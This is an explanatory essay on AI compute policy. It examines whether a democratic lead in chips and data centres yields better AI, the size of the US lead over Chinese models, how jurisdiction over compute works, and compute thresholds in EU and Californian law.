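# Democratic leadership in AI and the role of compute policy

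## The argument and the terms it uses

Many governments, researchers and AI companies want democracies to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and they see computing power as the way to achieve this. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), by three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarizes the case. It argues that countries that host computing power can tax it, control who has access to it and regulate its use, so democracies can shape AI for the better if they lead in it. This argument combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

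### Compute, chips and data centres

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known of these chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan and depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The chips run in data centres, large buildings that supply them with electricity and cooling. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, with a capacity of more than 200 megawatts. That is about a fifth of the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

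Training builds a model. The developer feeds it text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both take compute, so a shortage of chips may limit how good a model a country's companies can train and how many people, firms or army units can use it.

Two units recur in the policy debate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations in its training run. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, estimate that training compute for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. That is a doubling about every five and a half months. Chips differ in speed, so analysts also count them in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100. Two chips that each have half the performance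 of an H100 make one H100-equivalent. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

Governments are interested in compute partly because it is physical. The other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are information, which is easy to copy and hard to stop at a border. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, Montreal and elsewhere, describes compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable (an owner or a government can keep others from using it). Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies.

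Hosting compute does not amount to controlling it. Jurisdiction is a government's legal authority over a place, a company or a product, and different governments can have jurisdiction over a data centre's site, its operator and its chips. In an example from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Microsoft builds a data centre in Kenya. Kenya has authority over the site, but the operator is American and the chips come from foreign suppliers. Remote access, which means renting chips in another country over the internet, adds a customer who may live under a third government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that compute on a country's soil "does not guarantee sovereignty over AI", and claim only that it makes influence much more likely.

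### From the entente to the compute coalition

The argument took much of its present form in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expected powerful AI to improve human health more or less by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to do the same for democracy or peace. If anything, he worried that it might harm them, since better propaganda and surveillance are useful to autocrats. He therefore thought democracies would have to bring about the outcome they wanted.

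Amodei's best guess at how to do it was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a paper that the RAND research institute was about to publish. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. It would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer those that supported it a share in the benefits of AI. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. Eventually, even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in his essay *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against America's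 own security interests.

Amodei later added, in a January 2026 essay reported by The Decoder, that democracies should use AI for national defence but never in ways that make them resemble autocracies. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda entirely.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, starts from the idea that the political system in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules and norms for everyone else. It focuses on the Chinese Communist Party, as the authoritarian government best able to build such AI, and describes two hypothetical versions of the year 2028.

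In the first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, the rules that forbid or license sales of goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. It has also disrupted distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the same abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with a striking new ability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, democracies use that time to set rules, and the United States has more leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

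In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted AI faster across its economy and armed forces, its hackers have got deeper into foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world, especially poorer countries. In its introduction, Anthropic goes further and describes China overtaking America. The gap between models in this scenario looks similar to the one in May 2026, when Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Anthropic fears that the gap will stay small while the models become far more powerful. The company sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it has a financial interest in these policies.

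*The Compute Coalition* followed less than four weeks later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues shift the focus from AI models to data centres, asking where the next ones will be built and whether a wider group of democracies can host them. One of the three advised the US Commerce Secretary from 2023 to 2025. They support their recommendations with a financial model of data centres in ten countries. They use "coalition" to mean a loose network of partners with no formal structure, and they want democracies to advance relative to other countries rather than data centres to be built faster everywhere.

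### What "lead", "democracy" and "for the better" mean

A lead in AI is easiest to understand as the time a rival needs to match a capability that the leader has now. A lead in compute is instead a ratio or a share. In 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China 14 percent, according to estimates that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. This more than fivefold advantage in compute existed at about the same time as a lead of some months in models. A politician who promises that democracies will lead could mean either. A country can also lead in use. Anthropic ranks the quality of models first among four fronts of the competition, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability, but it grants that China could make up for slightly weaker models by using them sooner and more widely. If leading means using AI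 most, a country has to do more than keep chips from rivals.

The definition of "democracy" determines which countries belong to the coalition. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which collects expert ratings of political systems, offers two definitions of democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes electoral democracy as free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, in which parties can compete and speech, the media and civil society are free enough for the contest to be reasonably level. Liberal democracy adds a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. Other raters use different criteria. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), Freedom House scores political rights and civil liberties, while the Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation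 and political culture.

The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in V-Dem's ratings for 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years, although its elections held up. Its score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Nord and colleagues classify India as an autocracy, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat it as a democracy and rely on its electricity supply to put their coalition well ahead of China's. A coalition of countries that V-Dem rates as liberal democracies would therefore exclude the United States, which has most of the compute. Admitting all electoral democracies would bring the United States back in but still exclude India.

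The definition of democracy affects the argument as well as which countries count as democracies. The usual reasons for trusting democracies with AI are that their press exposes accidents, their courts restrain the police and their legislatures question ministers. Those are mostly features of the thicker definition, which requires more than elections. If a country counts as a democracy only because it holds elections, those reasons may not apply to it.

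"For the better" has at least three meanings in this literature. AI might be safer, meaning less likely to cause a catastrophe through accident, misuse or loss of control. It might respect rights, so that governments don't use it to watch and silence their citizens. Or its benefits might reach most of the world. A lead affects each of these differently. Safety depends on whether the leader has time to take precautions and uses it. Rights depend on the limits a government accepts on its own conduct, since a country could test every model for help with biological weapons and still use the models that pass for mass surveillance. Wide sharing depends on which countries the leader allows access, and export controls work by excluding some.

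These aims can also conflict, as with open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. This spreads the benefits but also lets users remove the safeguards, which is why Anthropic counts the Chinese practice of publishing powerful models as a danger.

### Five premises

With the terms in place, the argument comes apart into five premises.

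1. More compute brings more capable AI. If developers could reach the frontier with few chips, through cleverer methods or through distillation, a country might hold most of the world's compute and still have its rivals close behind.
2. Authority over compute gives control over what people build and run on it. To tax or inspect a data centre is a long way from having a say in how a model behaves, and the argument needs some route from one to the other.
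3. Policy can keep most compute in democracies. Governments would have to keep advanced chips from rivals, and also make it possible to build enough data centres at home and in allied countries.
4. A clear lead gives time for safety and strength in negotiation. The thought is that companies in a close race skip careful tests and governments hesitate to regulate them, while a country well ahead can afford both caution and hard bargaining.
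5. Democracies will use this control better than authoritarian states would. Here the argument turns from what democracies are able to do to what they will in fact do.

Someone who accepts the first three premises has reason to think that democracies can hold power over AI. Whether that would be "for the better" depends on the fourth and fifth, which both leave a good deal open. The fourth is about time, but a government with a two-year lead could use it to work on safety or to extend the lead to three years. The fifth is only that a democracy would use AI better than the Chinese Communist Party would, which could be true even if the democracy used it badly. That may be enough if the realistic alternative to a democratic lead is an authoritarian one, but it settles much less if the alternative is an agreement between the two sides or slower development everywhere.

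### Keeping a lead and steering AI

Two kinds of policy follow from the premises. Lead-keeping policy affects who has compute. Its main examples are export controls and faster permits for data centres. Steering policy affects what people do with compute. It includes safety tests before a model's release and limits on how the police or the army may use AI.

Steering policy can use a compute threshold, so that only models trained with more than a set number of FLOP face extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act contains such thresholds, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence notes in *What role can compute play in AI governance*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a stronger version for the United States. Models above a threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could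 speed up the other three risks. The government could block a release. He also proposes limits on the state, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Amodei calls for tighter chip controls in the same essay, so he supports both sorts of policy.

The three recommendations in *2028*, by contrast, are all meant to keep the American lead. Anthropic asks Washington to close the loopholes in chip controls, restrict distillation and promote exports of American AI. (The company released a proposal for testing laws separately, alongside Amodei's June essay.) The paper's two scenarios likewise differ in how far ahead the United States is, and in the better one it also uses its lead well. Anthropic doesn't describe a 2028 in which America is two years ahead and uses that lead badly.

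Every lead-keeping policy could succeed without making AI safer or more respectful of rights. This would happen if the chip controls worked, the data centres went up on time and American models were 24 months ahead, but Congress had passed no testing law and federal agencies ran the best model over bulk data they had bought about their own citizens. A steering law can also exist without a lead, as in the European Union, which has one on the books but hosts less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute.

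One reason for the separation is that the policies act on different people. Export controls restrict foreigners, who have no vote. Safety tests and limits on surveillance restrict a country's own companies and officials, who have lawyers and lobbyists and can argue that the rules will make them lose the lead. A single measure can serve both purposes if its drafters want it to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government able to speed up approvals can bargain with developers, and they suggest asking for clean power, investment in the grid or tax commitments in return. The government could also ask for safety tests. They claim only that once powerful AI is in democratic countries, governments will be more able to coordinate its governance "if they choose".

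## Whether more compute means better AI

The United States has at least five times as much compute as China by most counts, yet in 2026 its best public models were less than a year ahead. This raises doubts about the first premise, that more compute brings more capable AI. Compute may matter less than Anthropic and the Carnegie researchers suppose, or it may matter a great deal, with even a large advantage giving only a short lead.

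### How compute becomes capability

The most direct way to get better AI from more compute is a larger training run. Under scaling laws, a model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds compute and data. The returns diminish, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute already used. According to Anthropic, most past gains in AI came simply from using more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, finds that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which makes it easier to train more capable models.

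Developers also use compute to run experiments. They don't know in advance which model design or mix of data will work, so their researchers test ideas before committing to a full training run. With more chips they can test more ideas, and some of those ideas will produce a better model from the same hardware.

Inference matters for capability as well as for sales. Many current models do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer, which uses more compute per query. Sales also pay for more chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

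The last route is AI that helps with AI research. Developers have used models for years to write code and tune chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, places these uses on a spectrum that ends with models building their successors without human help, which may be near but is not yet possible. If models did most of the research, much of the work that scientists do now would run on chips, and a lead in compute could reinforce itself. Rhodium leaves open whether this would give the front-runner a decisive lead or happen gradually.

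### Who has the compute

A country can host compute, its companies can own it, and its industry can produce it. Epoch AI's published figures for the three differ a good deal.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters in the country, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute that companies own, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest owners alone) | just over 5% |
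| Compute that has ended up in the country since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute from the leading chip company, 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: under 4 |

Epoch AI's cluster figures come from a list of about 500 large systems that its researchers identified from public information. The list held only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the shares describe a sample. China's share is especially uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems, and China reveals little about its computing.

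The ownership figures start from chip sales, so they cover far more of the world than the cluster data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had supplied and divides them among their owners. Google held about a quarter of the total, several times as much as all Chinese companies together. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American in these figures but as Malaysian in the cluster data. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

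Epoch AI introduced the import figures in October 2026 and updated them in November. They use customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up, so China's 10 percent includes chips made in China. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference between that figure and China's 5 percent share in the ownership data. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips would raise the ownership share to about 8 percent.

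China looks weakest in production, mainly because Huawei can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. (The American side of this comparison depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan.)

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the effect of these limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of its cooling towers and parked cars to judge which buildings were running. Epoch AI estimates that the site had a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, all from Huawei's own Ascend chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about equal to that of the world's largest data centre in August 2024. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, still fewer than the first Colossus had in February 2025.

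Even these comparisons may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their maximum rated speed, and real performance depends on the task and the software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, ran into these problems when Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

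The most useful figure for judging what Chinese developers can build is the compute they can access by any route, at home or abroad. Rhodium Group expects America's installed compute to be six or seven times that amount in 2027, unless Washington enforces its controls much more strictly.

National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute goes into the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers, all American, used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose posts and adverts for Instagram. A country with less compute could narrow the gap at the frontier by giving a larger share of it to one or two developers. This has limits, though, because OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while all Chinese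 companies together officially owned a little over one million.

### How far ahead American models are

The most detailed public estimate of the lead comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

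CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyberattack skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

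where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a point above it succeeds about 73 percent of the time. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. DeepSeek V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own tests, by contrast, put V4 about level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them used unpublished tasks, so a developer could hardly have trained on them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 78 percent.

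There are reasons to doubt CAISI's figure too. CAISI is an agency of one of the two competitors, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. It also gives each field a fifth of the weight, although cyber skills and abstract reasoning had only one of the nine tests each. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points in cyber skills and 33 in abstract reasoning, but never by more than six in science and mathematics, which together count for just as much. The estimated lag would probably be shorter if cyber skills and abstract reasoning had less weight.

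Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models. That figure and the eight-month gap measure different things. When most models score above 90 percent on a test, even a large difference in ability changes the score by only a few points. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task, although their scores on the three maths competitions were nearly the same. A small percentage gap may mean the cheaper model is good enough for a business, but it is a poor guide to how long China needs to catch up.

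Later Chinese models came closer to American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. In cyber skills, it matched an American model from four months earlier.

In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks". According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), K3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks and in some tests matched or beat it with far less computing power.

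Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3's hacking. For *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI asked it to attack 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the attack once in ten attempts. These tests cover only hacking, so they don't show how far behind Kimi K3 was overall.

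The British institute had earlier put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most of this evidence fits a lead of roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. That estimate covers only models that people outside the laboratories could test, and developers on either side may have had better ones in-house.

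### Why a large gap in compute gives a lead of months

Much of the answer is arithmetic. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, which means that it doubles about every five and a half months. Suppose that a Chinese developer always has a fifth of its American rival's compute and that both amounts grow at this pace. The Chinese developer can match today's American training run once its own compute has grown fivefold. That takes a little over two doublings, or about 13 months. In general,

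lag = doubling time × log₂(compute ratio)

A sevenfold advantage in compute gives a lag of about 15 months, and a fourteenfold one about 21. Better methods shorten these lags because they let a developer reach the same result with less compute. For example, if better methods halve the compute needed every eight months and both sides learn them at the same time, a fivefold advantage gives a lag of only seven and a half months.

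The formula is too simple to serve as a forecast, but it suggests that compute can matter a great deal even if the lead is only months. It also shows that a long lead is hard to get. Even with no improvement in methods, a 24-month lead, the top of the range Anthropic hopes for, would take about twenty times the rival's compute. The formula would fail if a lead in compute made the leader's progress accelerate, as it might if AI took over AI research.

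The share of compute that Chinese companies own has fallen, according to Epoch AI, which should have made the lag longer, but the British estimates show it getting shorter recently. If both sets of figures are right, something else must have helped Chinese developers.

American companies and officials mostly point to distillation. To distill a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, along with the reasoning behind them when it can get it. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers independently. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Beijing calls the accusations baseless.

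Distillation could explain why Chinese models did well on familiar tests and worse on new ones in CAISI's results. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center think tank, compared it in DW to a school that teaches pupils to pass tests. But training on public benchmark questions, or reporting only flattering results, would produce the same pattern without distillation. Neaher also credited much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. These accounts include no estimate of how many months distillation saves.

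Distillation is a limited substitute for compute. It needs a better model to copy, so it can bring a follower close to the frontier but is a poor way to get past it. Anthropic notes that it also takes a fair amount of compute. Where distillation works, it weakens the premise because American compute produces better AI but some of the benefit goes to China.

Admirers of Chinese developers credit their efficiency. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that American chip curbs had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient", and that they build comparable models for a tenth of the cost. CAISI's figures show a smaller advantage. It compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. An American company therefore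 also sold this level of ability cheaply. The prices users pay are also, at best, a rough guide to the compute used in training.

Anthropic replies that efficiency multiplies compute and can't replace it. A method that doubles what a chip can do helps the owner of a million chips more than the owner of a hundred thousand, and finding such methods takes experiments, which require chips. This is right about the race for first place, but it is less reassuring about any fixed level of danger, such as the ability to break into a company's network. Better methods keep lowering the compute that such an ability requires, so countries and groups with few chips will reach it sooner, however far ahead the leader is by then. Cheaper AI also doesn't seem to reduce the demand for chips. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that analysts expected demand to keep rising after Kimi K3.

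That leaves talent and foreign chips. There is little dispute about talent, since Anthropic describes the researchers in Chinese laboratories as world-class. Chinese developers also train on American chips, including smuggled ones and ones they rent abroad. This supports the premise more than it undermines it, because engineers at laboratories that go to such trouble to get compute evidently think it matters.

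### Whether the best model decides the competition

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts most of this. His main objection is that having the best model may not matter much for national power. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to *2028* in his ChinAI newsletter, he argues that power comes from how widely a country uses a technology. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, and found that all of them took a long time to spread.

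His example from military history is electricity, which changed armies gradually, over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics and less through new weapons. Anthropic expects AI to change them quickly, and writes that a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years".

Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if its models were equally good. He says China has a "diffusion deficit". For instance, it has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. If he is right, a small American lead in models is less dangerous than Anthropic fears, because the United States also leads in adoption. A slower timetable also changes the case for export controls, because over ten years or more China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may encourage it to.

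However, AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to install wiring and motors, whereas an AI company can offer a new model to every customer on the day of its release. Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is some evidence of fast adoption. Firefox's developers also put Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to use almost immediately. With early access, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A reader of Ding's newsletter added that the argument gives too little weight to AI that rapidly improves itself, which no earlier technology could do.

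Ding considers this possibility and points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising the AI. An army or a hospital system would have far more to reorganise. Both sides may be right about different uses. Finding flaws in software needs few people and little organisational change, so a six-month lead could matter there. Most economic and military gains require institutions to change more, so a few months are unlikely to make much difference to them.

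Compute would still matter if adoption were slow. A country that uses AI widely needs chips to run it, so Ding's argument implies that compute matters less for training and more for inference, where China is also short of capacity. But the chips and the models can come from different countries. Ding notes that Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Americans can therefore adopt Chinese AI, and they can run open-weight models on their own hardware.

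## How control over compute becomes control over AI

An American company can run a Chinese model such as Kimi on servers in Virginia. Officials can inspect the data center, tax it or cut off its electricity, but none of this changes how the model answers a question. The second premise, that authority over compute gives control over what people build and run on it, holds only if officials can use their authority over the hardware to control the model.

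### Why governments start with hardware

The fullest account of such routes is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Girish Sastry of OpenAI and 18 colleagues published in February 2024. It starts from four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms: compute is detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to it) and quantifiable, and few companies supply it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. An inspector can count the chips and calculate how many operations they perform. A government can affect thousands of users by regulating a few suppliers.

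Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Analysts can estimate this from public information, as Epoch AI did with satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Governments can also keep an international register of AI chips, or require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs.

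Allocation means directing compute towards some projects and away from others. A government might give chips to medical researchers, spread AI development across more countries, or join other governments in one large project. It could also try to change the overall pace of AI progress.

Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules. One proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that their owner could run small jobs but couldn't combine thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Another would require several parties to agree before a risky training run could start. Sastry and colleagues disagree with one another about which of these ideas are desirable, and some of the technology doesn't exist yet.

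Compute controls work best on the amount of computing a developer uses. An official who learns that a company trained a model on 50,000 chips for three months can roughly guess how capable the model is, but can't tell whether it will help a stranger write malware or whether its developer will sell it to a secret police force. Governments can therefore use compute to find the developers that matter and put pressure on those who break a rule, but the rule itself has to be about models and their use.

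### Territory, ownership and supply

A country can have authority over AI compute because it is on the country's territory, because the country's companies own it, or because they supply the chips (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025, *AI Compute Sovereignty*). Most countries have little AI compute on their territory. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training.

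International law recognises a state's authority over its own territory and also over its own companies when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimate how much compute the United States can reach by combining the two. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operated each one. American companies ran 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total by investment value, which the researchers use as a rough measure of computing capacity. About 54 percent of the world's capacity was in the United States itself. (That figure covers the large cloud companies' data centres in general, so it is lower than the American share of AI clusters.) The share within reach of American law is then

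0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

or about three quarters. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the foreign investment and found little public information about Chinese projects. Supply extends American influence further. Every AI project for which they could identify the chips used American designs.

These are only legal claims. Richardson and colleagues note that whether a claim becomes control depends on a government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states. Three cases show how much that control can vary.

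The first is the earlier example of a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. Kenya can inspect the data centre, tax it and withdraw its permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Kenya can also make the operator work with local partners and keep certain data in the country. However, the US government can give orders to Microsoft, and both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data to the government wherever it is stored. Kenya's one bargaining advantage is that it can invite a competitor, since it is one of five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators.

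In the second case, an Emirati company owns a data centre full of Nvidia chips. The Emirates now has authority through both territory and ownership, and it can direct the state-owned utilities that supply the electricity. American authority is strongest before the chips leave, when Washington can attach conditions to the export licence. After delivery, Washington can punish a breach by refusing further chips, but the licence doesn't let it turn off the chips already there. If the operator were American, Washington could order it to shut out a customer the same day.

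In the third case, a European company rents chips in Texas to train a model. American authorities have authority over the building, and probably over its owner and the chip supplier, but their authority over the European customer is less clear. Export rules cover the movement of goods and technology, and the US Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to foreigners' remote access.

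The European Union has authority over the third company's model even though it has none over the data centre. The AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a developer offers in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. That authority comes from the EU's power to regulate its own market, and hosting more compute would add little to it.

| Power | American-owned data centre in Kenya | Emirati-owned data centre with American chips | European developer renting chips in Texas |
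|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Kenya on site; the US through the company's records | The Emirates; the US if the export licence provides for it | Texas and the US on site; the EU through the developer's documents |
| Tax | Kenya on local activity; the US on the parent company | The Emirates | Texas and the US on the data centre; the home country on the developer |
| Switch off | Kenya through permits and electricity; the US through orders to the company | The Emirates; the US can only withhold later chips | American authorities or the data centre's owner |
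| Set conditions | Kenya on the site; the US on the company and the chips | The US before delivery; the Emirates at any time | The US on the data centre; the EU on models offered in Europe |

Some governments have noticed that having infrastructure on their own territory still leaves them dependent on others. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with different standards for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products for foreign governments. Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, find that these products increase local control over infrastructure and data, but often leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers in a different way.

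### Thresholds, reports and tests

The most common steering policy based on compute is a training threshold. A standard formula estimates the compute needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

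Consider a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This would take about three and a half months on 20,000 H100 chips working at 40 percent of their rated speed, so it would be hard to hide from the company that owns the data centre.

The model falls under the European law but not the Californian one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The laws also differ slightly in which computation counts towards the total. The European total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Californian total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or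 other material changes, with no mention of synthetic data. If the developer in the example used another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, the total would reach 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the model would fall under both laws.

None of the AI laws in the EU, California and New York lets a regulator shape a model just because it is large. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* summarises the duties these laws impose. The EU requires documentation of general-purpose models and a summary of their training data, with extra duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting for models that pose a systemic risk. California and New York require incident reports and published risk assessments, and they protect whistleblowers. The European Commission has the strongest power: it can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the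 EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses.

Both laws use compute as a yardstick because legislators wanted to regulate the most capable models without burdening every start-up, and the number of operations is easier to measure than the danger a model poses. Neither threshold depends on where the chips are. A country with no data centres could pass the same law, although a developer might leave a small market rather than comply.

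The American thresholds are also politically insecure. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order that aimed to override or penalise burdensome state AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). OpenAI has instead proposed that Congress write the Californian and New York laws, and a similar one from Illinois, into federal law and then bar states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this arrangement as "reverse federalism".

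Reporting rules depend more directly on the hardware. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

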